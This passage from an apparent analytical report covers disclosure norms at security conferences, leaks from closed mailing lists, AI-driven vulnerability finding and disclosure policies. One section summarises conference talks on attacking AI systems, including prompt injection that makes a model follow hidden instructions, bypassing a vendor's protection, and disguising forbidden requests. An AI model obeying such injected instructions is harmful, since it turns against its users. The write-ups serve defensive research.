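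The call for speakers mentions no label between RED and none. A speaker who wants guests to warn their colleagues but not the newspapers, which is roughly what AMBER is for, would have to arrange that herself. Most speakers probably accept the default, so the organisers could end up with permission to record most of the programme. In 2025, as Aitel noted, they recorded none of the talks. Even with permission, the organisers might keep the recordings for guests instead of publishing them.

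Aitel's own message shows how much an attendee can disclose without recording anything. He told a public mailing list that two speakers, whom he named, had demonstrated their method by finding one or perhaps two zero-days in the built-in software of a popular consumer device, which he did not identify. Under the Chatham House Rule he could have mentioned the zero-day but not the speakers, and under TLP:RED he could have mentioned neither. Presumably the talk carried no such restriction. Offensive AI Con had set aside the hotel library for restricted talks, and a small separate room makes a RED label easier to apply because the speaker can see exactly who is present.

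The Gordon Research Conferences, where scientists discuss unpublished results, have a stricter rule than the two security conferences apply to their ordinary sessions. They announced it as early as 1937, according to Frontiers of Science. Their *Policies* treat everything a participant presents in a talk, on a poster or in discussion as a private communication. Nobody may quote it, including on blogs and social networks, without the contributor's written approval. Nobody may record a lecture or photograph a slide without written consent. The organisers also ask authors not to mention the conference in later papers, and participants must accept all these terms to attend.

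Under the Gordon rule, participants may not repeat what they hear until the speaker is ready to publish it under her own name, whereas the Chatham House Rule lets them repeat it at once as long as they don't identify her. Scientists have good reason to prefer the Gordon rule, since a biologist with an early result wants credit for it and fears that a rival will publish first. The rule suits security less well, because users outside the room may need the information long before the speaker is ready to publish it.

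### The same talk under four rules

Suppose a speaker at a closed venue reveals the Harbour flaw before Harbour's developers have fixed it. One listener works for a company that uses Harbour and also manages the computers of 20 client hospitals. She wants to warn her company, tell the developers, write about the flaw on her blog, and build a tool that tests for it.

| | Chatham House Rule | TLP:RED | TLP:AMBER | No rule |
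|---|---|---|---|---|
| Warn her company | Yes, without naming the speaker | No | Yes, and its clients, if they need to know | Yes |
| Tell the maintainer | Yes, without naming the speaker | Only if the speaker agrees | Only if the speaker agrees | Yes |
| Write about it | Yes, without naming anyone present | No | No | Yes |
| Build on it | Yes | Perhaps, if she shows nobody | Yes, within her company and for its clients | Yes |

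The Chatham House Rule gives the hospitals no protection. The listener could publish a working exploit without breaking the Rule, as long as nobody could tell from it who had spoken. When a talk covers an unpatched flaw, an organiser who relies on the Rule alone protects only the speaker, and everyone else has to depend on the listener's good sense. Having no rule would be only slightly worse, though the listener is bound by her employment contract and the law in both cases.

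Under AMBER, the listener may warn all 20 hospitals. She may not tell the developers, even though they could repair Harbour for everyone, because they are neither her colleagues nor her clients. Under AMBER+STRICT, she could not tell the hospitals either. Under GREEN, she could tell the developers, assuming they count as part of the cybersecurity community, but she could also tell thousands of other people. No TLP label lets her tell the developers and nobody else, so a speaker who wants that has to say so explicitly.

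The last row of the table is uncertain because TLP governs sharing, not use. Under RED, the listener could arguably write an exploit for herself. Openwall, a project that hosts two private mailing lists where the makers of Linux and similar operating systems hear about flaws before the public does, has a stricter policy. Its *Operating system distribution security contact lists* allows members to use the information only to fix the flaw for their users or, in rare cases, to protect their own essential systems.

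How listeners use what they hear matters more when a talk is about AI-driven flaw finding, because the speaker may be presenting a method that works on many programs. A listener could use the method to find 30 flaws in other software without repeating anything she heard. It is unclear under TLP whether she owes it to the speaker to keep those flaws confidential.

### When a label stops a defender

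Under RED, the listener knows that 20 hospitals are exposed but is not allowed to warn any of them, or even to tell her manager why she wants to switch Harbour off. She can protect her own company if she has the authority to switch it off without giving a reason, but most engineers need someone's approval.

Making her wait can protect other defenders when a fix is already scheduled. Openwall forbids members of its list to send their customers even an undocumented fix before the agreed date, because attackers could learn the flaw from one distributor's update and use it on the other distributors' customers. The restriction works because everyone on the list is preparing to release a fix on the same day, at most two weeks away. If a conference speaker has told no maintainer and set no date, the listener's silence leaves the hospitals exposed for as long as it lasts.

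Under the standard's definition, RED often seems to be the wrong label. FIRST reserves it for information that people cannot act on effectively without significant risk to the privacy, reputation or operations of the organisations involved. The listener could act on the Harbour flaw by restricting access to the program, so AMBER would fit better. But a speaker could use the word "reputation" as an excuse to choose RED for a flaw that would embarrass somebody. Openwall objects to that wording and tells its members to read it as risks to users, not to their own organisations.

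The listener should ask the speaker for permission, preferably before leaving the room. The speaker may have told the developers weeks ago, or may be willing to change the label once someone points out the problem. Organisers could prevent most of these cases by refusing any RED talk about an unpatched flaw unless the speaker has already informed the maintainer. Openwall similarly requires anyone reporting a Linux kernel flaw to go to the kernel's security team first and wait for a fix before telling the list. It also asks reporters to consider what members could reasonably do with the information during the embargo, which conference speakers could also consider about their audiences.

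TLP has no exception for emergencies, so if the speaker refuses, the listener has to break her word or leave the hospitals exposed. A private warning to the developers would probably be the least harmful breach, since it need not reach anyone who would misuse the information. But speakers who expected guests to break their word in this way might show them less.

### Leaks from closed mailing lists

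All of these rules assume that guests obey them and that nobody else is listening. Conferences leave few records that could test these assumptions, but closed security mailing lists have a longer history, and some of it suggests that the assumptions don't always hold.

Security Digest, better known as Zardoz, was one of the email lists on which people shared security flaws around 1990. Neil Gorsuch ran it from 1989 to 1991 and approved subscribers case by case, much as the organisers of a closed venue do. Most were system administrators. Members rightly worried that details would spread to hackers, who went after the list's archives. It was an open secret that its messages circulated among them.

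A later list, vendor-sec, began in early 1997 as a private channel for Linux distributors, according to Openwall's *vendor-sec*. Members used it to discuss flaws and coordinate fixes. In January 2005 someone circulated a researcher's exploit for Linux in a message that falsely carried Stefan Esser's name. Esser (2005), in *Kindergarten on vacation*, blamed "kids" who had stolen the exploit. Aitel (2005), in *Things look bad for vendor-sec*, considered a leak from the list that month a serious blow to it and called vendor-sec "kind of a dumb idea to start with".

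Others doubted that vendor-sec was to blame for the stolen exploit. Florian Weimer (2005), on the Linux kernel mailing list, saw no hard evidence of a systematic leak, apart from occasional blunders, and suspected that the forgers wanted to discredit vendor-sec. Alan Cox (2005) replied that people who blamed it for the exploit had no information and were speculating wildly. The case is weak evidence about closed lists, because a thief who broke into the researcher's computer would have got the same file.

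The evidence of a break-in six years later is much better. Marcus Meissner, the moderator of vendor-sec, reported in *Vendor-sec hosting and future of closed lists* (2011) that he had found an intruder's backdoor on the list's server. The intruder had probably got in on 20 January, about five weeks before Meissner noticed, and had likely been reading the members' email. Meissner asked members to stop sending embargoed reports to the list. He also pointed out that 80 to 100 people received each message, so a member could always have leaked one.

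Meissner (2011) posted this on a public list on the evening of 3 March. The attacker read the post, got back into the server and wrecked its software. About six hours after his first message, Meissner replied to it and declared vendor-sec "dead and gone". Even perfect discretion among the members would not have protected their secrets, because they kept them on an old machine that nobody had time to maintain. An unrecorded talk avoids this risk because it leaves no archive to steal.

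Another embargo failed in May 2026. Hyunwoo Kim had found two Linux flaws, together known as Dirty Frag, that could give an attacker full control of a machine. Help Net Security's *Dirty Frag* (2026) recounts that he told the kernel's maintainers privately on 29 and 30 April, then sent the details and an exploit to the distributors' private list on 7 May. The same day, someone else published details and an exploit for one of the flaws. Kim then published everything with the distributors' agreement, noting that no patch existed.

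The timing looks like a leak from the list, but nobody knows who the other person was, according to The Record's *Dirty Frag Linux kernel hit by second major bug*. Kim had also sent proposed patches to a public kernel development list, so an outsider could have worked out the flaw from those. The other person could also have found the flaw independently, which is known as rediscovery.

Rediscovery weakens every rule about what guests may repeat, because people outside the room can find the same flaw on their own. Linus Torvalds, who created Linux, complained that researchers using the same AI tools kept reporting the same bugs to the kernel's private security list. Tom's Hardware's *Linus Torvalds says AI bug reports have made the Linux security mailing list almost entirely unmanageable* quotes him as calling such bugs "pretty much by definition not secret". According to new kernel documentation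 quoted in Slashdot's *Linus Torvalds*, several researchers often find the same bug on the same day. Torvalds overstates the point if he means every bug that an AI system could find, since some take an unusual method or a great deal of computing. But a speaker who found a flaw with a widely available tool should assume that someone outside the room will find it too.

### Why a short delay can still be worth having

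The people who ran the lists drew a more modest lesson from the leaks than Torvalds did. They accepted that secrets leak and tried to keep fewer of them, for less time. After the break-in at vendor-sec, Solar Designer, who was setting up its successor at Openwall, wrote in *Re: Closed list* (2011) that people overestimated the value of the old list's contents. He planned to make the new list's contents even less valuable by limiting embargoes and sending discussion of anything other than medium-severity flaws elsewhere.

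A little arithmetic supports him. Suppose that *n* people know a secret and that each has the same small chance *r* of letting it slip on any given day, independently of the others. The chance that it survives for *d* days is

(1 − r)^(n × d)

If each of 100 people has a 1 in 5,000 chance of leaking a secret on any given day, a figure invented for this example, the secret has an 87% chance of lasting a week, a 76% chance of lasting two weeks, and a 17% chance of lasting 90 days. If only ten people know, it has an 84% chance of lasting 90 days. People are not equally careless, and the formula leaves out break-ins and rediscovery, which make long secrets riskier still. But it shows why a large group may be able to keep a secret for a week but is unlikely to keep one for three months.

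A one-week embargo can be long enough. Openwall allows a maximum embargo of 14 days on its lists, prefers less than seven, and suggests that even a few hours of warning may help in extreme cases. It admits only distributors with a record of releasing fixes within ten days of a flaw becoming public, because slower ones would gain little from hearing early. In 2023 a researcher told one of these lists about Zenbleed, a flaw in AMD processors, two days before he announced it. Those days fell on a weekend, but Alexander wrote in *Re: linux-distros list policy and Linux kernel, again* that members had still appreciated the notice.

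This reply is convincing for a list whose members can all produce fixes. It applies to a conference only if someone uses the delay to repair something. If a hundred guests keep quiet for a week but nobody tells Harbour's developers, the hospitals gain nothing, and any guest could leak what they heard.

TLP labels also have no expiry date, so a RED talk stays RED until the source changes the label. People who report a flaw to Openwall's private mailing list must propose a publication date at the start and, on that date, publish enough detail for people outside the list to fix the flaw too. A conference could borrow both requirements by asking each speaker who wants a RED label to name the day it ends.

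## Talks on AI that finds flaws, and talks on attacking AI models

A sharing rule matters most when a talk describes an unpatched flaw, which most talks on AI security don't do. At [un]prompted in March 2026, the most common topic was protecting AI systems.

### Fifty-three talks in four boxes

Schneier (2026) wrote *AI Security* after attending the October 2026 edition of the same conference. It divides the field into security of AI, security with AI and security from AI, and he wanted researchers to know which of the three they were working on. The first category includes both people who break AI systems and people who protect them. Separating those two groups helps when considering disclosure, so the grid below sorts work by whether AI is the tool or the target, and whether the work is attack or defence.

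| | AI is the tool | AI is the target |
|---|---|---|
| Attack | 14 talks | 7 talks |
| Defence | 14 talks | 19 talks |

The categories and counts are this report's own, not the organisers', and are based on the titles and short descriptions in ai-era.pages.dev's *[un]prompted Conference* and conference-intel.pages.dev's *[un]prompted 2026*. Of the programme's 55 items, 53 were talks and two were opening remarks.

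"AI used to attack" covers any talk in which AI finds or exploits flaws in software or hardware, even if the people running it own the product. "AI used to defend" covers talks on AI that repairs code, helps write safer code, watches for intruders or investigates a break-in. Attacks on AI systems include tricking a model and finding flaws in the software around it. The last box has so many talks partly because it includes those on how companies govern their own use of AI.

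Four talks fit two boxes, so the table adds up to 54:

- Heather Adkins and Four Flynn of Google presented one system that finds flaws and another that repairs them.
- Mudita Khurana of Airbnb proposed a way to evaluate AI agents that find a flaw, confirm it, patch it and test the patch.
- Aaron Brown and Madhur Prashant of Amazon's cloud business released a kit for training openly available models as security agents, which could serve either side.
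- Peter Girnus and Derek Chen of the security firm TrendAI described FENRIR, which uses AI to look for flaws in AI products and therefore belongs in both attack boxes.

Three talks fit neither category. Daniel Miessler described his personal AI setup, Dan Guido explained how he had rebuilt his security firm around AI, and a US Army officer talked about getting soldiers to adopt AI tools.

A reader who counts searching for flaws in order to fix them as defence would move many of the talks in the top left box to the box below. People have long argued over whether such work is defence.

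Speakers on the two topics also have different budgets. The attendee wkandek had the impression that speakers from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI use tokens (the units of text that AI companies charge for) as freely as they like, and thought this set their talks apart from those on breaking models. Searching a huge program with AI takes a lot of tokens, but a lone researcher can try to mislead a chatbot for very little money.

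### The narrower programme at Offensive AI Con

The organisers of Offensive AI Con listed 13 topics in their 2026 call for speakers, all under the heading of the offensive use of AI. They asked for talks on finding flaws, writing exploits faster and running cyber operations with little human help. They also wanted talks on small models deployed on the target, and on identifying targets "both cyber and kinetic" (kinetic is a military term for physical force). One topic covered ethics, including the unintended acceleration of cyber-warfare.

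None of the 13 topics was an attack on a model, and none mentioned patching, although the organisers described the conference as partly about patching flaws quickly. A speaker could still propose a talk on patching. The organisers of [un]prompted sought speakers for their October edition on everything from offence to national policy.

No account of Offensive AI Con's October 2026 meeting has turned up, so the best evidence of what people show there comes from 2025. Aitel picked out two talks. One was the demonstration on a consumer device's built-in software. In the other, Jason Garman and Aaron Brown presented Cyber-AutoAgent, a tool that anyone could already download and that tests web applications for weaknesses. They claimed it at least matched the published score of XBOW, a company that builds automated attack tools, on XBOW's own test problems. Aitel thought the XBOW figure was probably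 well out of date.

A third speaker, noperator, explained how to use language models to decide which code to examine first. According to the abstract of a fourth talk, Thinkst's *From Benchmarks to Breaches* (2025), the software that builders of such tools wrap around a model to make it capable increasingly becomes its main limitation.

### From choosing code to checking a patch

Most automated tools for finding and repairing flaws run some version of the same five-step loop. The Harbour flaw, a missing check on who may fetch a file, is a good test of each step.

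The tool first chooses which code to examine, because a large program has too much to study closely. A model asked to score each part separately tends to give inflated scores, so noperator had the model rank the parts against each other instead. It also helps to know where flaws usually occur. Jenny Guanni Qu of the firm Pebblebed studied 125,000 recorded changes to the Linux kernel and found that bugs tend to go unnoticed at the boundaries between its subsystems. The average security bug in that data goes unnoticed for 2.1 years. In Harbour, a good tool would start with the code that handles requests from outside.

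Next, it proposes a flaw. Older tools called fuzzers skip this step and run a program on huge numbers of random inputs to see what breaks, whereas a language model reads the code. Schneier (2026), in *LLMs are Getting a Lot Better and Faster*, quotes Anthropic's description of its Opus 4.6 model looking at past fixes to find similar bugs that nobody had addressed. The proposed flaw is still only a guess. According to *The AIpocalypse or how LLM-based exploitation is the new normal*, people in 2025 often sent their guesses to developers without going further, and the developers got very tired of them. Guesses also accumulate inside a single company. At [un]prompted, Scott Behrens and Justice Cassel of Netflix described closing 200 AI-generated findings at once.

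The third step is to prove that the flaw is real. The tool works out how an outsider could reach the suspect code, builds an input and runs the program on it. If the program crashes, the flaw is probably real, and a person can repeat the test. *Vulnerability Research Is Cooked* argues that AI agents suit this work well because each attempt clearly succeeds or fails and an agent can keep trying indefinitely.

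But Harbour would hand over another user's file and keep running normally. To prove that flaw, a tool has to log in as one user, request another user's file, and determine that access should have been denied. In their talk on this kind of flaw, XBOW's Brendan Dolan-Gavitt and Vincent Olesen treated automatic checks on logins and permissions as what lets an agent find it.

The tool then writes a patch. For Harbour, it would be a few lines that compare the file's owner with the person asking.

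Finally, it checks the patch by running the proof again, which should now fail, and then the program's ordinary tests, which should still pass. Both checks are needed because a patch that refused every request would stop the proof from working but leave the hospitals with no documents. Even a patch that passes both may leave another route to the flaw open, so a maintainer still has to read it.

An attacker needs only the first three steps of the workflow that *The AIpocalypse* describes. In the fourth, an agent turns the crash into a working exploit and gets past the program's protections. Defenders and attackers can use the same tool until they have to prove the flaw.

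### DARPA's test of the whole loop

The AI Cyber Challenge was a competition for systems that run the loop without human help. DARPA, the US Defense Department's research agency, held the final in August 2025, and seven teams competed. The organisers adapted well-known open-source projects and planted flaws in them. Carney, in *Announcing the Winners of DARPA's AI Cyber Challenge*, gave these results for all the teams together:

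| | Semifinal | Final |
|---|---|---|
| Planted flaws | 59 | 70 |
| Planted flaws found | 22 (37%) | 54 (77%) |
| Planted flaws patched | 15 (25%) | 43 (61%) |
| Average time to patch | 2 hours | 45 minutes |
| Real flaws found | 1 | 18 |

A team proved a flaw existed by submitting an input that reproduced the crash, and repaired it with a change to the source code. Patches earned more points than discoveries. Teams also found real flaws that nobody had planted.

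The average cost was about $152 per successful task, but a task was not always a repair. It could be a proof, a patch, a correct assessment of someone else's flaw report, or a bundle of related entries. The teams spent $359,000 on computing and AI models in the final, which implies about 2,400 successes, many of them by different teams on the same flaw. Dividing the whole sum by the 43 planted flaws that at least one team patched gives about $8,300 per flaw, though a maintainer running one system would pay a different amount.

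The systems were also uneven in ways the totals don't show. 42-b3yond-6ug had the second-highest score for discovery and the second-lowest for repair. Theori came third overall although only 44% of its submissions were correct, compared with 91% for the winner, Team Atlanta. In a competition, points from correct submissions can make up for wrong ones, but a volunteer maintainer who received Theori's output unfiltered would spend more than half her time on mistakes.

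In the competition, automatic repair worked much better on planted flaws than on real ones in C. The systems found 12 real flaws in Java programs and patched 11, but patched none of the six they found in C programs. The Linux kernel is written in C, as is OpenSSL, a library that encrypts much of the internet's traffic. Six flaws are too few to support a firm conclusion, and the teams used models such as GPT-4.1 and Claude Sonnet 4, which newer models have since surpassed.

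DARPA had required the teams to release their systems as open source. Four came out on the day of the results, and the other three were scheduled for later in August. The challenge projects and data were scheduled for October, because the organisers still had to tell maintainers about some of the flaws. So anyone, including attackers, could get the tools about two months before the record of what they had found was due to be released.

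### Carlini, Google and AISLE

Nicholas Carlini, a research scientist at Anthropic, gave the talk that drew the most attention at [un]prompted in March. In "Black-hat LLMs", he reported using Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, to find several flaws in the Linux kernel that an attacker could exploit over a network. One, in the code for sharing files between machines, had been there since 2003. He said he had never found a flaw of that type before and now had "a bunch".

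Lynch (2026) reports in *Claude Code Found a Linux Vulnerability Hidden for 23 Years* that Carlini did little more than point the agent at the kernel's source code and ask where the flaws were. Lynch searched the kernel's records and counted five flaws that Carlini had reported or fixed. Carlini also had several hundred crashes that he had not sent to the maintainers, because he had not had time to check them and refused to send unchecked reports.

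Anyone can verify the five fixes in public records, which matters because Carlini works for the company that sells the model. Outsiders can't yet judge the several hundred crashes, some of which may be duplicates or harmless bugs. Second-hand accounts have also been unreliable. wkandek's notes credit Carlini with 22 numbered flaws in Linux, which looks like a mix-up with Firefox. *Partnering with Mozilla to improve Firefox's security* (Ben Asher, Lucas and colleagues, 2026), which Carlini co-wrote, describes 22 flaws that Opus 4.6 found in the Firefox browser in two weeks. Mozilla rated 14 of them high severity, equal to almost a fifth of all the high-severity Firefox flaws it fixed in 2025.

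In Google's talk, Adkins and Flynn presented Big Sleep, which looks for flaws by itself, and CodeMender, which writes patches. Big Sleep had already found a zero-day in SQLite, a small database built into many other programs, and TrendAI's speakers cited that discovery in their talk on FENRIR. Large companies such as Google are well placed to run both systems together because they can patch their own code without asking anyone, whereas CodeMender's patches for other people's code are only suggestions.

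Adam Krivka and Ondrej Vlcek of AISLE, a startup about a year old, presented a result that was easier to check. OpenSSL's January 2026 update fixed 12 flaws that AISLE's AI had found and the company had reported. Three had been in the code for more than 20 years, although OpenSSL is among the most closely studied programs in the world. The speakers claimed hundreds more findings in other software, including the Linux kernel. AISLE has a commercial interest in advertising such numbers, but the fixes released by OpenSSL's maintainers are independent evidence that those 12 flaws were real.

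All three talks suggest that careful human review misses many flaws, but the number found is little indication of how many remain. The talks also concern software with unusually good maintainers. The Linux kernel, Firefox and OpenSSL have people who respond to valid reports, while much of the software in a hospital does not.

### Talks on attacking models

Six [un]prompted talks in March were purely about attacks on AI systems, and FENRIR was partly about them. Most relied on some form of prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in material an AI system will read, so the system follows the attacker instead of its user.

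The speakers covered several classes of product:

- Piotr Ryciak of the security firm Mindgard reported 37 flaws in AI programming tools from more than 15 vendors.
- Sean Park of TrendAI dealt with systems that read identity documents for banks and similar businesses.
- Johann Rehberger, who has reported many such flaws, covered office assistants and programming tools. At least one vendor had already added a protection, and he had found a way round it.
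- Avishai Efrat and Roey Ben Chaim of the firm Zenity found thousands of business agents that their owners had left open to the internet. They released the tool they had used to look for them.
- Joey Melo of CrowdStrike tested more than 100 ways of disguising a forbidden request on nine leading models.
- Wes Ring and Josiah Peedikayil of the payments company Block attacked their own company's open-source agent and reached employees' laptops.

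The vendors' responses are much less clear. Block was both the vendor and the attacker, so it had nobody else to tell. For FENRIR, the makers of the affected AI products had patched 21 of the more than 100 flaws that TrendAI had found since mid-2025. The descriptions of the other talks mostly name the products but omit the fixes, whereas AISLE's talk used the fix as evidence.

Part of the reason is that success means something different. Rerunning a crash in OpenSSL gives the same answer each time, but the same prompt may work on a model once and fail on the next attempt. Melo needed more than 17,000 prompts, and what a test like his produces is a rate. Suppose that an attack works on a fraction *p* of attempts, independently each time. The chance that at least one of *k* attempts succeeds is

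1 − (1 − p)^k

A vendor that cuts an attack's success rate from 10% to 1% per attempt can truthfully announce a tenfold improvement, but an attacker who can try 100 times still has a 63% chance of getting through.

For this reason, many of the 19 defensive talks were about limiting the damage rather than fixing the model. Andrew Bullen of the payments company Stripe described controls on where an agent can send data and which actions need a person's approval. Ilia Shumailov, who runs a startup in this field, argued that the pattern of attack and counter-attack is broken and that developers should look for formal guarantees.

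Vendors also give talks of this kind. At the June 2026 conference at Stanford, two OpenAI employees spoke about real-world attacks on AI agents, and two people from Google described a layered defence for the company's office software. A vendor presenting an attack on its own product can put protections in place first, while an outsider has to rely on the vendor to do so.

### Whether a tool that repairs is therefore defensive

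People who build automated attack tools often call the work defensive, because the same tool that finds a flaw can write the patch. Carney ended his DARPA presentation by describing automated patching as fast, cheap and available to all. *The AIpocalypse* argues instead that AI agents currently favour attackers, though it expresses hope that better code will follow.

The defensive claim assumes that defenders get the tool first, that they repair flaws as fast as the tool finds them, and that users install the patches. If any of these assumptions fails, users can be left exposed. Even if DARPA's results held everywhere, so that defenders patched 61% of flaws, and half of users installed each patch in time, the tool would protect a given user from about 31% of the flaws. That would be much better than nothing, unless the tool also helped someone exploit the other 69%.

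Defenders sometimes get the tools first. Axios' *Anthropic's new model is a pro at finding security flaws* (2026) reported that Anthropic's team tried Opus 4.6 on open-source code before releasing the model and found more than 500 serious flaws. Anthropic later held back its Mythos Preview model from general release. Willison (2026) remarked that calling a model too dangerous to release is a great way to build buzz, but he expected that the caution was justified this time. Mythos Preview produced working exploits 181 times when Anthropic reran an earlier experiment.

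The objection is that the lead is short and that few defenders share it. Carlini found his kernel flaws with a model that was already on sale. Sergej Epp of the firm Sysdig told the same conference that intruders working with AI had gone from stolen credentials to full control of a cloud account in eight minutes. By the autumn, Bruce Dang of the firm Calif claimed in the abstract of his keynote at Ringzer0's *FALL//2026 Conference* (2026) that a Linux kernel exploit now costs less than $20.

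A short lead can still be valuable. When Carlini repeated his search with models released roughly four and six months before Opus 4.6, they found only a small fraction of the flaws, so an attacker limited to those models would have missed most of them. But the AI company decides which defenders get early access, and it has no reason to consider a firm like Harbour's.

Repairs are less certain to keep pace. In DARPA's final, the teams patched 80% of the planted flaws they found, up from 68% in the semifinal, and 45 minutes is very quick for a patch. Outside a competition, though, people cause the delay. Carlini's several hundred crashes were waiting for one person to look at them. Somebody also has to review each patch, and writing it faster does not speed up the review. If a tool produces 40 valid reports a week for a project that can handle 25, the backlog reaches 780 in a year, and anyone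 else with the tool can find the same flaws before they are fixed.

Optimists reply that a program contains a limited number of flaws, so new discoveries should eventually slow down. That seems right for old code that rarely changes, but less so for code that developers add to every day, often with AI.

The last premise is the weakest, because no tool can make a hospital install Harbour's patch. At the March conference, a group of experts announced the Zero Day Clock to draw attention to how quickly the time between a flaw's appearance and its first exploit is shrinking. IBM's *Security Intelligence* discussed the group's demands, which include making software companies liable for flaws. In the abstract of the other Ringzer0 keynote, Daria Bahrami of Dreadnode cited attacks on hospitals and their suppliers as evidence that recovery remains slow while AI speeds up the attacks.

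According to Forrester's *Harness up for our Black Hat 2026 recap*, David Weston argued at the Black Hat conference in August 2026 that "patch faster" is becoming a precarious strategy, and that developers should build software in ways that prevent flaws, for example by using languages that rule out common memory errors. The next day, Yan Shoshitaishvili described attempts to rewrite important C and C++ libraries in one such language, Rust, but the rewritten libraries still had bugs.

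The claim that such a tool is defensive therefore depends heavily on the product. It is strongest for a browser like Firefox, which has a large security team and can update itself on most users' machines within days. It is much weaker for the software inside a cheap household device, whose maker may have stopped issuing updates and whose owner may not know that updates exist. The two speakers who demonstrated their flaw finder on consumer firmware in Oceanside in 2025 chose one of the hardest cases for the claim.

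## Disclosing flaws that AI finds in software

Most large finders of software flaws use coordinated disclosure, in which they report a flaw privately and give the vendor time to fix it before they publish. Their rules date from a time when a skilled team might find a few flaws a year in any one product. AI companies now report thousands of flaws. In November 2026, Google and Anthropic announced that they would give vendors less time.

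### Project Zero's 90+30 rule

Project Zero is a Google team that looks for flaws in widely used software, including Google's own. Before the team existed, its researchers had spent more than a decade letting vendors decide when a flaw became public. During that time, many fixes took over six months and some never came, according to Project Zero (2019). Google (2010) proposed a 60-day limit for critical flaws, which the company changed to 90 days in February 2015.

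From 2021 to November 2026, Project Zero followed its *90+30 policy*, which gave vendors 90 days to release a fix. If the vendor met the deadline, the team waited another 30 days before publishing the details, so that users could install the fix. If the vendor missed it, the team published straight away. A vendor that committed to releasing a fix within 14 days after the deadline could have the extra time, but the details still came out by day 120. For flaws that attackers were already using, the policy cut the 90 days to seven, with three days' grace. Other firms adopted the policy, including the security company Trail of Bits in its *Vulnerability Disclosure Policy*.

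Project Zero counted 1,927 flaws from February 2015 to July 2025 that could qualify for the grace period. Vendors fixed 85% of them within 90 days and another 12% within the grace period. The remaining 60, about 3%, became public without a fix.

The team had a serious defence for publishing those 60. A typical report covered only one step of a complete attack, and an attacker skilled enough to build the rest could usually have found another flaw to use. Publishing a handful of unfixed flaws therefore helped attackers very little, while the threat of publication made vendors fix flaws faster. Willis (2021), writing for the team, acknowledged others' concerns about opportunistic attacks. The defence holds only while unfixed cases are rare and attacks are hard to build from a report. AI makes building those attacks easier, and a shorter deadline could leave more flaws unfixed when they are published.

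### Announcing that a report exists

In July 2025 Project Zero began a trial of telling the public about each report within about a week of sending it. Willis said the team would name the vendor or project, the affected product, and the dates of the report and the deadline, but would hold back all technical details until the deadline. The trial also covered Big Sleep, Google's AI system for finding flaws.

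The trial targeted a delay that Willis called the upstream patch gap. A chipmaker may fix a flaw in its driver (the software that controls the chip) months before a phone maker includes the fix in an update. Until then, the phone's owner is exposed, and the phone maker may not know that a fix exists. A public notice gives the phone maker a reason to contact the chipmaker.

In *Google Project Zero Changes Its Disclosure Policy*, Schneier (2025) liked the added pressure on vendors but thought that notices with no indication of severity could cause unnecessary panic. A hospital that sees a product it uses on the list can do little except worry or call the vendor. He also noted that Google benefits when its findings reduce confidence in a competitor's product. A reader, Ian McKellar, replied that half the flaws then on the list were in Google's own products. This is good evidence that Google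 was not singling out rivals, although Google still decides where its team looks.

Willis accepted that the notices would be a nuisance for vendors whose products go straight to users, but denied that they would help attackers. He was probably right about attackers who read code by hand, since they already know that any large product has flaws. The notices may be more useful to an attacker who has an AI tool and a limited budget and must choose which product to search, because they show where a good team has just found something serious.

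### Anthropic's rules for flaws that Claude finds

Anthropic's *Coordinated vulnerability disclosure for Claude-discovered vulnerabilities* covers flaws the company finds in open-source software, and in closed-source software that it has permission to test. A separate policy covers reports that outsiders send to Anthropic.

Anthropic generally has a human security researcher confirm each finding before reporting it. It discloses in the report that AI found the flaw and includes a candidate patch if one exists. Before sending many findings to one project, it tries to agree on a manageable pace with the maintainers.

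Anthropic's original disclosure deadline was 90 days for every flaw. For reports sent from 1 January 2027, maintainers get 30 days for critical or high-severity flaws and 45 days for the rest. *Updating our coordinated vulnerability disclosure policy timelines* (2026) gives the reasons: AI can now help write fixes, and a flaw found with one model is increasingly likely to be found by someone using another. The company reported seeing more of these rediscoveries but gave no rate.

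The deadline has many exceptions. A maintainer who is making progress may get 14 more days on request. For flaws that attackers are already exploiting, the target is seven days, with a possible extension of seven more. Anthropic may set a different timetable for critical infrastructure, for flaws that require a change to an internet standard, and for mistakes that recur across many projects. If a maintainer does not answer within 15 days (30 under the old rules), Anthropic aims to bring in an outside coordinator and still publishes when the deadline expires.

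Anthropic generally accepts the maintainer's severity rating when the two disagree, so from 2027 a maintainer who rates a flaw medium rather than high will gain 15 days. Most maintainers will presumably rate flaws honestly, but those short of time will have a reason to rate them too low.

Under the last clause, Anthropic will generally wait 30 days after a patch is released before publishing full technical details, down from 45. It may publish sooner if the details are already public or would help defenders against an ongoing attack, and later if the patch is hard to install.

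Anthropic's new deadlines do not cover findings that no human has reviewed, such as those from OSS Scanner, its free scanning service for open-source projects. Zorz (2026) noted in *Anthropic vulnerability disclosure deadline drops to 30 days for serious bugs* that the company did not say which deadline applies to them. Unreviewed findings could make up much of what is found as scanning becomes routine.

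### Counting reports and patches

Anthropic publishes a running count of its findings on a web page that went up in May 2026. Coopersmith (2026), in *Anthropic's coordinated vulnerability disclosure dashboard*, copied the main figures the next day, and eWeek's *Anthropic Mythos Finds 23,019 Vulnerability Candidates as Patching Lags* recorded the rest. The November figures come from Anthropic (2026).

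| | 22 May 2026 | 2 November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Candidate flaws | 23,019 | 37,966 |
| Confirmed by reviewers | 1,726 | 6,009 |
| Disclosed to maintainers | 1,596 | 5,087 |
| Projects that received reports | 281 | 680 |
| Known to be patched | 97 | 629 |
| Patched share of those disclosed | 6.1% | 12.4% |

The share of flaws that had been patched doubled in just over five months but was still low. Coopersmith pointed out that "disclosed" here means reported privately to a maintainer, so most of the 5,087 flaws were not public.

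The share of reported flaws that have been patched can be low even when maintainers aren't ignoring reports. Suppose a company sends ten reports a day for 180 days and maintainers fix every flaw exactly 90 days after hearing of it. On the last day, the dashboard would show only half of the flaws as patched, because the company would have reported the other half less than 90 days earlier.

But delay cannot explain all of the flaws without known patches. Anthropic had sent 1,596 reports by 22 May, and by 2 November all of them were more than 160 days old. Even if all 629 known patches were for flaws in those early reports, about 61% of those flaws had no known patch. The true share may be somewhat smaller, because Anthropic later removed duplicates from its totals, and maintainers may have declined to fix some flaws or fixed them without Anthropic noticing.

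Anthropic had six outside security firms check its findings, and they confirmed 94.2% of those they reviewed. Anthropic's *About this dashboard* (2026) says this rate includes duplicates and flaws that a maintainer is unlikely to fix. The rate also covers only the 6,376 findings that the firms reviewed, with priority for the most serious, and it could be much lower for the other 31,590 candidates. Of the reports that maintainers had received by November, 63% were sent without the firms checking them. Some maintainers had asked for unchecked findings.

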